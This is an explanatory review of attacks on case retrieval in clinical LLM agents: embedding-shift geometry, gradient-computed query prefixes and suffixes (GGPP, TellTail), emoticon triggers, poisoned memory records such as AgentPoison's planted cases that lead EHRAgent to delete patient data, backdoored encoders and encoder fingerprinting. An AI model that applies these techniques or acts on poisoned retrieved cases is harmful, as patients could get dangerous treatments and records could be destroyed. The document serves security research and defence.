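# Security of case retrieval in clinical LLM agents: adversarial queries, poisoned records and defences

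## How a clinical agent finds and uses similar past cases

A clinical agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a medical task in several steps. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "agent" for systems that do more than answer a single question, for example by calling a database or another tool, keeping a memory from step to step, or using intermediate results in later steps. They reviewed 223 studies of such systems and found that the research was concentrated in benchmarks and controlled tests, and that clinical adoption lagged behind adoption in many other fields.

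When given a new patient or question, some clinical agents search a collection of earlier ones and pass the most similar to the language model along with the new problem. Artificial intelligence researchers have called this approach case-based reasoning since the 1980s. In *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025) apply its four classic steps to LLM agents: retrieve relevant cases, reuse the knowledge in them, revise the resulting solution to fit the new problem, and retain the new problem and its solution for future use. The retrieval step is an instance of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents of any kind and adds them to a model's input. Much of what researchers know about attacks on case retrieval comes from work on RAG in general.

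### What a case contains

Hatalis and colleagues describe a case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and some metadata, such as the date and origin of the record. Real systems often keep less. *ClinicalAgents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a store of patient cases, each with the diagnostic evidence, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. A radiology system may store reports and accept an X-ray as the query. EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital databases, stores questions it has already solved, each with the code that produced the answer.

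The harm from a bad retrieval depends on what the case store holds. A wrong patient case or radiology report gives the language model a misleading diagnosis, finding or treatment, while a wrong solved task gives it misleading code, and the agent may then write and run something similar.

Li, Du and Guo (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, train an agent to condense past cases into general diagnostic rules. A bad case could presumably still influence such a rule after someone deletes the case itself.

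In a simplified example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain. The cause is an aortic dissection, in which the inner layer of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, tears and blood forces its way into the vessel wall. The hospital's case store has only three records: an earlier dissection that matches well, a heart attack treated with clot-dissolving drugs, and an ankle sprain. The ankle sprain is useless as a precedent for this patient. The heart attack is a dangerous precedent because clot-dissolving drugs, which can save a patient with a blocked coronary artery, can cause fatal bleeding in a dissection.

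### From stored record to prompt

A person or a program first writes a case to the store. An encoder, a model that turns text or images into lists of numbers, then produces the case's list, called its embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to items with similar content. An index stores the embeddings so that a program can search them.

The encoder usually processes only the problem part of the case. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who devised the AgentPoison attack, describe the store as a set of keys (past queries) and values (their solutions). The search compares the new query with the keys and returns the values stored with those that match. An attacker can therefore write a problem part that looks entirely ordinary, which gets the case retrieved, and put the false treatment in the solution.

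When a new patient arrives, the same encoder turns the description into a query embedding. The search then measures how closely this embedding points in the same direction as each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query embedding $q$ and a case embedding $c$,

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

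Suppose embeddings had only two entries (real ones have hundreds) and the dissection patient's query was (0.8, 0.6). Let the stored dissection be (0.6, 0.8), the heart attack (0.96, 0.28) and the ankle sprain (−0.6, 0.8). These invented vectors all have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dissection scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, the heart attack 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936, and the ankle sprain 0. The right case ranks first by only 0.024. Such a narrow margin is plausible in practice, because the records of two patients with sudden severe chest pain share much of their wording.

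The search passes on the $k$ highest-scoring cases, where the designer chooses $k$. Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024), in *CBR-RAG*, a case-based system for legal questions, write the rule in a form that carries over directly to medicine. With $E$ for the encoder, $x$ for the new problem and $p_i$ for the problem part of case $c_i$ in the store $C$,

$$R_k(x)=\underset{c_i\in C}{\operatorname{top-}k}\;\cos\big(E(x),E(p_i)\big)$$

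This rule returns $k$ cases however poorly they match, so with $k=3$ the ankle sprain reaches the model too. Hatalis and colleagues describe an alternative that returns every case whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which may mean many cases or none.

An exact search compares the query with every embedding in the store, which is slow when there are millions. An approximate index groups or links nearby embeddings in advance, so the search checks only the fraction likely to match, but it occasionally misses one of the true top $k$.

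The agent then adds the retrieved cases to the prompt, the text that the language model receives. Wiratunga and colleagues distinguish between including the full case and including only the supporting passage from it. Either way, the model uses the cases as context for the new problem. If they include solutions, it tends to follow their pattern, an effect known as in-context learning. This requires no retraining, so whatever the search returns can affect the answer immediately.

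A question-answering program produces text, which a doctor can still disregard, but an agent may go on to act. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, notes that agents increase the potential harm because corrupted context can lead to external actions as well as wrong answers.

### EHRAgent, a memory of solved tasks

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built EHRAgent for clinicians who need facts from electronic health records and would otherwise have to ask a data engineer. One test question is how many times a certain patient had a pH laboratory test in the last month. The information needed to answer it is spread across several linked tables.

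The agent first gives the LLM descriptions of the database tables, and the LLM notes which ones probably matter. The agent then searches its memory for the four most similar solved questions and adds them and their code to the prompt. The LLM writes Python code, and a separate component runs it against the database. If the code fails, the agent prompts the LLM for the likely cause of the error and tries again, for at most ten rounds.

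The memory starts with four examples that the researchers wrote by hand, none of which involved counting. Once the memory had grown, a search for cases similar to the pH question returned four counting questions about other patients, and their code contained the right logic to copy. EHRAgent with GPT-4 succeeded on 58.97% of 580 questions on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, compared with 51.73% without the growing memory.

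Those figures depend on a filter that a hospital would not have. Shi and colleagues knew the benchmark's correct answers, so they could store only successful runs. When they stored every finished run, right or wrong, ordinary mistakes in the store lowered success to 53.24% without any attack. On the hardest questions, which draw on the most tables, success fell to 34.48%, below the 42.74% that the agent achieved without a growing memory.

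The published version of EHRAgent ranks past questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, rather than by embeddings. Researchers who later attacked it replaced this part. Chen and colleagues used the neural encoders DPR and REALM, and added 700 solved questions to the memory because almost every attack succeeded against a store of four. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, mainly used a small public text encoder with cosine similarity. They retrieved four records per query and stored every run, on the grounds that users cannot judge whether the agent's result is right. The attack rates these studies report for EHRAgent therefore describe a modified agent. An attack that works by changing an embedding has no embedding to change in the original, although a planted question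 that copies the wording of a likely query could still rank high there.

In a memory like this one, it does no harm that a retrieved example concerns another patient. The model borrows the shape of the code and fills in the new patient's number. In a store of patient cases the other patient's particulars are the whole point, and ClinicalAgents shows how they enter the reasoning. Its query joins the evidence gathered so far with the diagnoses under consideration. For every finding $e$ that appears in the $n$ retrieved cases and is missing from the present patient's record, the system computes

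$$\mathrm{Imp}(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,e\in c_i}\cos(q,c_i)$$

and adds the finding to a list of possibly missing evidence if the score exceeds a threshold. With the old dissection among the retrieved cases, a CT scan of the aorta can make the list. With only heart attacks among them, nothing in the past cases points to that scan. Similarity counts twice in this design, since it selects the cases and then also weights what they contain. And because the query includes the current diagnoses, an early wrong guess may pull the search towards cases that agree with it.

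### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can alter the query without touching the case store. In a clinic, they might change a typed description of symptoms, a referral letter or an image file on its way to the agent. This is meant to move the query embedding so that the agent retrieves different cases. Medusa, for example, does this with medical images.

An attacker may also be able to write to the store. They may have direct access, for instance because an outside company hosts the database. Dong and colleagues showed that direct access is not necessary when all users of an agent share one memory, because an ordinary user can then cause the agent to save harmful records just by asking suitable questions.

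Some attacks require changes to both the collection and the query. In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker adds a few passages to the collection and manipulates incoming queries, without knowing in advance what users will ask or modifying the search software. AgentPoison also requires both in practice, since its planted cases take effect only when the query contains a trigger, a short string that somebody has to get into the query.

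Finally, an attacker can tamper with the encoder. A hospital that downloads a public encoder trusts whoever trained it, and a manipulated encoder can behave normally until a certain signal appears in the query. The ranking can then be manipulated even if all the hospital's records and queries are genuine.

Research has covered these positions unevenly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the first point at which each attack intervenes. Forty-two poison the stored knowledge, sixteen try to extract private data, five act at retrieval, and one exploits instructions inside retrieved content. Of the five that act at retrieval, three alter the query and two tamper with the retriever. Each paper counts only once, so combined attacks such as AgentPoison appear under poisoning. There is much less evidence on altered queries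 alone than on poisoning.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system, whatever their position. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the encoder's weights and can calculate how a change to the input will move its embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only use the system from outside. If the hospital uses a public encoder, anyone who learns which one it is has white-box knowledge of it.

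### A genuine record or a poisoned one

An attacker who can only alter the query can only make the agent retrieve records already in the store. Suppose that $k=1$ and that a small change to the chest-pain description ranks the heart attack case above the dissection case. The model then receives an accurate record, written by a real doctor, of a drug that was right for that patient but is wrong for the one now in the emergency department. A check on the record's origin would correctly pass it.

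A poisoned case is a record that an attacker wrote or altered. In this example, the attacker might add a convincing description of a dissection and list clot-dissolving drugs as the successful treatment. An unaltered query would retrieve the record because it matches so well. Because the record's content is false, a check on authorship or medical consistency could detect it.

Retrieval also returns genuine but unsuitable records when there is no attack. With $k=2$ in the example, the model always receives the heart attack case along with the dissection case and can compare the two. An attack on the query does more harm when it pushes the dissection case out of the top $k$.

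### Four measures of success

Chen and colleagues report four percentages that separate the stages of an attack. Their definitions are narrower than the names suggest.

| Measure | Share of | In which |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success rate (ASR-r) | queries with the trigger | every retrieved case is a poisoned one |
| Action success rate (ASR-a) | queries with successful retrieval of poisoned cases | the agent produces the attacker's chosen action |
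| End-to-end success rate (ASR-t) | queries with the trigger | the attack has its intended final effect on the system |
| Benign accuracy (ACC) | ordinary queries without the trigger | the agent's output is correct |

For EHRAgent, the chosen action is a reasoning step that proposes deleting a patient's data, and the final effect is the database command that deletes the data.

ASR-r is strict because it counts a query only if every retrieved case is poisoned. Chen and colleagues chose this definition because some agents filter the retrieved cases before using them, so a single genuine case could still lead to a correct answer. The definition also makes ASR-r depend on $k$. They planted two poisoned records for EHRAgent, and two records can fill the whole result only if the search returns no more than two. For an attack that only alters the query, this version of ASR-r would always be zero,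 since there are no poisoned cases to find. ASR-r then needs to be defined more broadly, as the share of attacked queries for which the search returns what the attacker wants, for example a heart attack case in place of a dissection.

ASR-t is not the product of ASR-r and ASR-a. In one EHRAgent experiment, GCG, an older method that optimised its trigger to influence the language model's output, reached an ASR-r of 9.4% and an ASR-t of 45.8%. Most of its successes must have come without a fully poisoned retrieval, perhaps because the trigger affected the output directly.

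Other papers define success differently, so a "success rate" of 60% can mean quite different things in each. Dong and colleagues report the share of test queries whose responses contain the intended malicious reasoning, regardless of what the search returned. *PIDP-Attack* requires the attacker's exact target answer to appear in the response.

ACC also needs a baseline. An attack that ruins ordinary answers would soon attract attention, so a low ACC is a weakness in an attack, but only if the same agent scores higher without it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the DPR encoder, the unattacked EHRAgent answered 73.0% of ordinary queries correctly with GPT-3.5 as its language model and 37.7% with Llama 3.

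## How small a change in the query is enough to change the cases returned

An attacker who can alter only the query has to move its embedding far enough for a wrong case to outrank the right one. The positions of the stored cases determine how far that is.

### The smallest shift that swaps two cases

Let $q$ be the query embedding, $a$ the embedding of the right case and $b$ that of a wrong one, all of length 1. Cosine similarity is then simply the dot product, and the right case ranks higher as long as $q\cdot a$ is larger than $q\cdot b$. Suppose that an alteration adds a vector $d$ to the query embedding. The wrong case draws level or overtakes when

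$$(q+d)\cdot(b-a)\ge 0$$

The shifted query may no longer have length 1, but this scales both similarities by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. Rearranged, the condition is $d\cdot(b-a)\ge q\cdot a-q\cdot b$. The left side can never exceed the length of $d$ times the length of $b-a$, and it reaches that maximum only when $d$ points in the direction from $a$ to $b$. The shortest shift that works therefore has length

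$$\lVert d\rVert_{\min}=\frac{q\cdot a-q\cdot b}{\lVert a-b\rVert},\qquad \lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\,a\cdot b}$$

Queries equally similar to both cases form a flat boundary between them, and the formula gives the distance from $q$ to that boundary. Because the boundary passes through the origin and $q$ has length 1, this distance is also the sine of the smallest angle $q$ must turn to reach the boundary.

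In the chest-pain example with two-entry vectors, that angle is only about 2 degrees. Those vectors were chosen for easy arithmetic, so the next example uses invented similarities that are slightly more widely spaced. The query has a similarity of 0.86 to the old aortic dissection, which is the right case. The other two cases compare as follows.

| Wrong case | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the dissection case | Smallest shift | Turn |
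|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.085 | about 5° |
| Ankle sprain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.46 | about 27° |

For the heart attack case, dividing the gap of 0.06 by $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.707$ gives a shift of about 0.085. For the ankle sprain case, dividing the gap of 0.56 by $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.225$ gives about 0.457. So the query must move more than five times as far to make the agent retrieve the useless ankle sprain case as to make it retrieve the dangerous heart attack case.

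The easiest cases to swap in score almost as high as the right one and tend to be worded much like it. The encoder usually processes only the problem part of a record, so the records of two patients with nearly identical symptoms but opposite treatments can have very similar embeddings.

The swap is easy because the gap in scores is small, not because the two stored cases are similar. If the dissection and the heart attack had a similarity of 0.95 to each other and the gap were still 0.06, the required shift would rise to about 0.19, or 11 degrees, because any movement of the query would change both scores by almost the same amount.

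### When other cases compete

The formula compares two cases at a time, but a search with $k=1$ returns a wrong case only if that case outranks every other case in the store. Each stored case has a Voronoi cell, the set of embeddings closer to it than to any other case, and the query starts in the cell of the right case. The smallest shift that moves the query out of this cell equals the smallest of the pairwise shifts, here 0.085. Moving it into the cell of a particular wrong case can take a larger shift than the pairwise one for that case, because other cells may lie in between.

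Suppose the ankle sprain's similarity to the heart attack is also 0.25. A shift of 0.457 straight across the boundary between dissection and sprain gives those two cases a dot product of 0.58 with the moved query, but the heart attack now has 0.61 and ranks first. For the sprain to rank first, the shift has to be about 0.460 and point in a slightly different direction. The extra shift is only about 0.003 with three cases, but it can grow when many other cases lie close to the query.

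*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to compute the true minimum. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item according to the stored items closest to it. The paper measures closeness by straight-line distance, which ranks vectors of length 1 in the same order as cosine similarity. For each stored item whose label is wrong for the query, the method finds the shortest shift that brings the query closer to that item than to every item with the right label. This is a convex quadratic problem, which computers can solve exactly in reasonable time. The paper also gives a lower bound that is quick to compute. For each wrong item, this calculation finds the pairwise shift needed to bring the query closer to it than to each right item separately, and keeps the largest. The lower bound is the smallest of these values across all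 the wrong items. For vectors of length 1, the formula above gives each pairwise shift.

They tested this on 100 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, changing the pixel values directly. The exact minimum change averaged 1.491 and the quick bound averaged 1.370, about 8% lower, so the bound is fairly tight. Moving each image towards a nearby item with a wrong label required a change of 1.851, about 24% more than the minimum, so the failure of such a simple attack is weak evidence that a store is safe. The calculation was also fast. Each image had about 54,000 possible wrong targets, but after sorting and screening the program solved fewer than three problems per image, and all 100 images took about three minutes on one server. Somebody with the embeddings of a similar number of cases could probably find the weakest spots just as quickly.

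### When the search returns several cases

A larger $k$ makes it easier for an attacker to bring a wrong case into the results, because that case only has to outrank the one in place $k$. It also makes it harder to push the right case out, because that case has to fall behind $k$ others.

With $k=2$ and three stored cases, the dissection case drops out of the results only if the heart attack and ankle sprain cases both outrank it, which takes a shift of 0.46 instead of 0.085. A real store would offer less protection, because it may hold hundreds of heart attack cases, and the fourth or fifth may be nearly as close to the query as the first.

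Exact calculation also becomes much harder. Each region now corresponds to a set of $k$ cases, which are the nearest neighbours of every embedding in that region. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) includes a proof sketch that each region is convex, with flat walls and no dents. There is one possible region for every way of choosing $k$ cases from $n$. For a store of 1,000 cases and $k=4$, there are about 41 billion, although some of them may be empty. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021), Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues note that each region can have up to $k(n-k)$ walls, here 3,984. Their method starts in the query's own region and works outwards through neighbouring ones until it reaches a region with a different majority label. For $k$ of 3, 5 and 7, it found shifts up to 25% shorter on average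 than those found by the second-best attack, so earlier attacks had made these classifiers look more robust than they were.

It is hard to tell from this work how much a larger $k$ helps. On a two-digit version of MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that the shortest successful shift their attack could find rose from 2.49 with $k=1$ to 3.79 with $k=9$, while the guaranteed lower bound stayed near 2.2. The true minimum for $k=9$ is therefore between about 2.2 and 3.79. These classifiers also take a majority vote, so one wrong neighbour among nine rarely changes the result. A language model reads all the retrieved cases and may not follow the majority.

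### From edited words to a moved embedding

All of this assumes that the attacker can add any vector to the query embedding. In practice, they change words or pixels, and the encoder determines what happens to the vector. If $E$ is the encoder, $x$ the original query and $x'$ the altered one, the shift is

$$d=E(x')-E(x)$$

Many values of $d$ correspond to no readable text, so we need to compare how far plausible edits move the query embedding with how far it has to move to change the top case. If replacing a word moves the chest-pain query by 0.02, the dissection case stays first whatever the direction. A move of 0.10 can bring the heart attack case to the top, but only if it is in roughly the right direction.

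Few experiments report the shift itself. A more common approach is to reword queries and measure how much worse the search results become. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, did this for eight encoders, and separately tested planted documents. They used four collections of queries: MS MARCO (web searches), NQ and HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) and FiQA (finance). A program made one of five kinds of change:

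- a misspelling in one longer word
- two words swapped
- one word replaced by a synonym
- the whole query paraphrased, by a language model or by translating it into another language and back
- all the stopwords, such as "the" and "does", removed

Their measure was nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results. With $r_i$ as the relevance of the result in place $i$,

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

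where $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ordering, so that a perfect result scores 1. If a query has only one relevant document, as most do in MS MARCO, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes lower. Li and colleagues report the drop as a percentage of the score for the original wording.

On MS MARCO, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced every encoder's retrieval performance by 22–27%. Paraphrasing reduced it by 13–20%, and removing stopwords by 3–10%. The effect of misspellings varied much more between encoders. Contriever, an older and smaller model, lost about 42%, and BGE-M3 about 17%. Qwen3, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose encoders built from large language models and trained to follow instructions, lost only 6–12%. Newer models were not always better, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed, both trained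 for queries that require reasoning, each lost about 27%.

The synonym figures probably overstate the weakness of the encoders. The program chose synonyms without regard to grammar, so "came out" in a question about a phone's release could become "arriving out". Some of the drop must come from queries that no longer made much sense.

Query length also matters. MS MARCO queries average six words, so one replacement changes a sixth of the text. HotpotQA queries average nearly 18 words, and paraphrasing them lowered retrieval performance by only about 3%. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) also suggests that longer queries are less sensitive to rewording. It found that GTE-Qwen2, from the same family as Li and colleagues' GTE, scored 5% higher after synonym replacement on BRIGHT, a set of 12 reasoning-heavy search tasks. Average query length in BRIGHT ranges from about 90 words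 to more than 800, depending on the task. A full patient description is closer in length to a BRIGHT query, while a one-line question to an agent like EHRAgent is closer to an MS MARCO query. Accidental rewording is therefore likely to affect the one-line question more.

These percentages are averages over random changes, not attack success rates. A lower nDCG@10 could mean that the right document slipped from first place to third and nothing harmful replaced it. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the most damaging one, or calculate which added words will move the embedding towards a chosen target, as in the GGPP attack. Results for random rewording therefore tend to understate the effect of deliberate rewording.

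### What makes an encoder sensitive

Li and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which encoders are fragile. The best predictor was the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen document embeddings. When this average is high, the embeddings lie in a narrow cone and the gaps between scores tend to be small. Across seven encoders on MS MARCO, the average had a correlation of 0.97 with the drop caused by synonyms and 0.91 with the drop caused by misspellings. However, seven encoders is a small sample, and paraphrasing showed no such clear link.

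In one experiment, spreading out an encoder's embeddings, the obvious remedy, did not make it consistently more robust to rewording. The researchers retrained a small Qwen3 encoder this way, and the average similarity on FiQA fell from 0.801 to 0.139 while search quality stayed the same. One possible explanation is that the retraining also makes each edit move the query further, which offsets the greater distance between cases.

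Within the Qwen3 family, a larger encoder seemed to handle misspelled queries better. Misspellings in NQ queries reduced retrieval performance by 17.4% for the encoder with 0.6 billion parameters and by 10.1% for the one with 8 billion.

### Drug names, abbreviations and typing errors

Clinical text is full of different names for the same thing. Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *DR.EHR*, tested how well encoders handle this, using hospital discharge summaries cut into 100-word passages. Each query named a disease, procedure or drug, and the encoder ranked the passages of one patient's record. The widely used general encoder bge-base scored 86.8 out of 100, averaged over three ranking measures, when the passage contained the exact words of the query, 71.6 when it contained a synonym and 57.2 when it contained an abbreviation.

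These tests did not involve an attacker, but one could exploit the same weakness with an innocent-looking edit. Replacing a term with its abbreviation in a referral letter leaves the meaning intact for any doctor, but may weaken the match with the right cases. Training can remove much of this weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained an encoder of the same size on medical synonyms, abbreviations and related terms, and it scored 86.0 on synonyms and 83.4 on abbreviations, compared with 83.3 and 72.1 for NV-Embed-v2, a much larger general encoder.

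A complete system may be less sensitive to small changes in the query than its encoder alone. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a program that answers questions from tables of clinical trial results. Using brand names for drugs, abbreviations for diseases or shorthand for drug classes changed the share of exactly correct answers by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. The program looks up values in a table rather than comparing patients, so these results are only loosely relevant to a case store.

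A query's style matters as well as its vocabulary. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) reports that rewording queries in a conversational style lowered the nDCG@10 of an embedding-based search by 11.6%. A semi-technical style lowered it by 9.9%, while a keyword-heavy style raised it by 3.0%. A patient's own account and a doctor's summary of the same illness may therefore retrieve different cases even when both are accurate.

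### Negation and numbers

Negation is more dangerous, because texts with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may score as highly similar. *Implicit Negative Feedback in Clinical Information Retrieval* (2016) cites an estimate that 39% to 83% of clinical observations are written in negated form.

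The problem also affects image searches. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested searches of chest X-rays using CheXagent, a model that links images and text. The model often returned images of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, for queries that explicitly ruled it out. Further training raised accuracy on negated queries by about 10–15% but slightly lowered it on ordinary ones.

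If an encoder is barely sensitive to the word "no", deleting that word from the query would hardly move the embedding, so the deletion alone might not change which cases are returned. But such an encoder also places patients with and without the finding close together. Their scores differ only slightly, and an unrelated edit elsewhere in the query may be enough to swap their ranking.

Negation can cause problems for word matching as well as for embeddings. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, searched for medical abstracts that contradicted a given claim. They scored each method by the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct result, averaged over the claims. BM25, a standard method that matches words, scored 0.109 on its own and 0.750 with a filter for negating phrases. A simple embedding search with the same filter scored 0.766. A more elaborate embedding-based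 method scored 0.023. In their abstract, they attribute this low score to negation being indistinguishable in the embeddings, but in their results section they suggest that a badly calibrated scoring formula was the likely cause, and their other figures support this.

A small change in a number could cause similar trouble. Reports of a blood potassium of 2.5 mmol/L, which is dangerously low, and 6.5 mmol/L, which is dangerously high, may differ by a single digit, but the treatments are opposite. A hospital would have to test whether its own encoder distinguishes between such patients.

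### Errors before any attack

Medical searches often miss relevant material even when nobody interferes. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts judged the first 16 passages returned for each query and found that none were relevant for 31% of the queries. The retrieved passages supported 40% of the statements that a good answer to a patient's question had to contain, but only 26% for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which are dense with history and symptoms.

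Researchers testing altered queries have to report what the same search returned for the original wording. Otherwise they will count some attacks as successful when the search had already missed the relevant case.

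## Altering the text of a query

An attacker who knows the encoder can compute text to add to a query so that the search returns a particular wrong record, even when the stored records are unaltered.

### Calculating what to add

*Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP). GGPP adds a short prefix to the query, made up of a few tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes as units. The prefix must move the query closer to a wrong passage chosen by the attacker, called the target, and away from the right one.

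As before, let $a$ be the embedding of the right passage and $b$ that of the wrong one, and let $q'$ be the embedding of the query with its prefix. GGPP searches for the prefix that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L = 1-\cos(b,q')+\lambda\cos(a,q')$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the loss gives to moving the query away from the right passage. With $\lambda=1$, the default, the loss is 1 minus the wrong passage's lead in similarity over the right one, so it drops below 1 when the wrong passage overtakes. In the chest-pain example, the query has a similarity of 0.80 to the heart attack passage and 0.86 to the dissection passage, so the loss starts at 1.06. Hu and colleagues used this formula for one of their four encoders and a version based on squared distances, with the same two aims, for the other three.

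At each step, the program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible replacement token in the prefix would lower the loss. It then tries some of the promising replacements and keeps those that lower the loss. It stops when the target is among the top $k$ results and the right passage is not.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an encoder allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token prefixes, and a search that starts far from the target usually gets stuck. GGPP therefore masks each word of the target passage in turn and measures how far the passage's embedding moves. It uses the words that move the embedding most as the initial prefix, so the query starts closer to the target.

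Hu and colleagues compared GGPP with GCG, an older gradient method that they adapted to the same task. With the Mistral-7B encoder, GCG moved the target to first place for at most 2.0% of queries in any collection, while GGPP did so for 11.3% to 38.1%. GCG lacked the second term of the loss, but this was probably not the main reason for the gap, because GGPP with $\lambda$ reduced to 0.1 still reached 37.4% on a collection where GCG reached 2.0%.

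### Results on four small collections

The four collections, none of them medical, described film professionals, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates, with 1,000 entries each. Prefixes were ten tokens long for SFR-Embedding-Mistral and five for the other encoders. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the target ranked first and, in brackets, the percentage for which it ranked in the top ten.

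| Collection | GPT-J-6B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film professionals | 68.4 (88.6) | 30.6 (41.6) | 29.8 (45.7) | 22.5 (22.5) |
| Basketball players | 31.3 (59.6) | 11.3 (29.6) | 25.5 (52.6) | 28.5 (28.9) |
| Books | 43.3 (63.8) | 38.1 (58.8) | 25.3 (61.8) | 18.7 (19.8) |
| Nobel laureates | 60.2 (77.9) | 28.8 (50.0) | 29.6 (65.0) | 71.6 (71.6) |

Hu and colleagues used three general language models, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, as encoders, but these were not very good at the task. GPT-J-6B failed to put the right entry in the top ten for almost half of the unaltered queries about film professionals. The researchers excluded such queries before measuring the attack. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which its developers trained for search, put the right entry in the top ten for 97–100% of queries. Its column matters most here because it is the closest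 of the four models to what a hospital might install.

That column ranges from 18.7% to 71.6% with the same encoder and prefix length, so a hospital could not infer its risk from its encoder alone. The two figures in each cell are nearly equal, so the prefix almost always either put the target first or left it out of the top ten.

Tuning $\lambda$ can raise these rates. On film professionals with Mistral-7B, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 raised first-place success from 30.6% to 40.1%, while raising it to 2 cut success to 16.6%. A high $\lambda$ rewards the search for moving away from the right passage, even in directions that lead nowhere near the target.

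A retrieval system can handle ordinary edits well and still have this weakness. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well search systems match reworded claims to fact-checks and found SFR-Embedding-Mistral comparatively steady, including under changes of dialect and the typing errors common on social media.

The published prefixes are noticeable, though, and many look like garbled names. One is the name of another Nobel laureate, and the search returned that laureate's entry. It is debatable whether that is a malfunction, since the query now mentions two people. The medical equivalent would be to write "heart attack" before a description of a dissection, which a doctor reading the query would probably notice.

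### Longer additions and unknown encoders

Later work achieved much higher success rates against much larger collections. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, added 30 tokens to the end of short general-knowledge questions to make the search return a chosen passage on an unrelated subject. The collection held 8.8 million web passages, which they did not modify. When the search used the encoder for which they had calculated the added tokens, the chosen passage ranked in the top three 99.4% of the time on average. They did this for 19 encoders, including one from OpenAI whose weights they did not have.

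Nearly all of these additions contained words from the target passage, almost five on average. Garra and colleagues then barred the additions from using the half of the vocabulary most closely related to the target. Copied words almost disappeared, but the success rate fell only to 91.4%. An addition can therefore cause a passage to be retrieved without naming the passage's subject, and a filter that looks for a second diagnosis in the query would miss such an addition.

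In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) showed the same gap between closeness and meaning by changing the document store instead of the query. Gupta computed a string of meaningless characters for each query and inserted it among the documents. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, these strings scored higher than the best relevant document for 93–99% of queries, depending on the encoder.

Barring related words also made additions much less transferable between encoders. An addition calculated for one encoder worked on other encoders 56.2% of the time without the restriction, but only 3.0% of the time with it. An attacker who does not know the encoder can therefore still do well by using the target's own vocabulary, though this makes the attack easier to spot.

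Garra and colleagues wanted additions that work on only one encoder, because such additions reveal which encoder a system uses. They sent the system ten queries for each of 19 candidate encoders and checked which queries changed the subject of its answers. From the answers alone, they were right about 49 of 53 encoders, including in the total 34 for which the correct result was that the encoder was not among the candidates. Keeping a public encoder's name secret is therefore weak protection, although 190 strange queries might attract attention in a hospital's logs.

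A repeat of the test used about 2,400 medical question-and-answer passages. The query asked about common neurological disorders, and the text added to it was meant to retrieve passages about kidney disease instead. The rate of correct verdicts was again 92.5%, which would hardly be possible unless the additions regularly replaced the neurological passages with ones about kidneys. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing a clinical agent, but the passages contained general medical information rather than patient cases.

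### Emoticons

The text added to a query does not have to be calculated separately for each query. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used emoticons, which are faces typed with punctuation marks. A query containing an emoticon almost always returned passages containing the same emoticon, whatever the passages were about.

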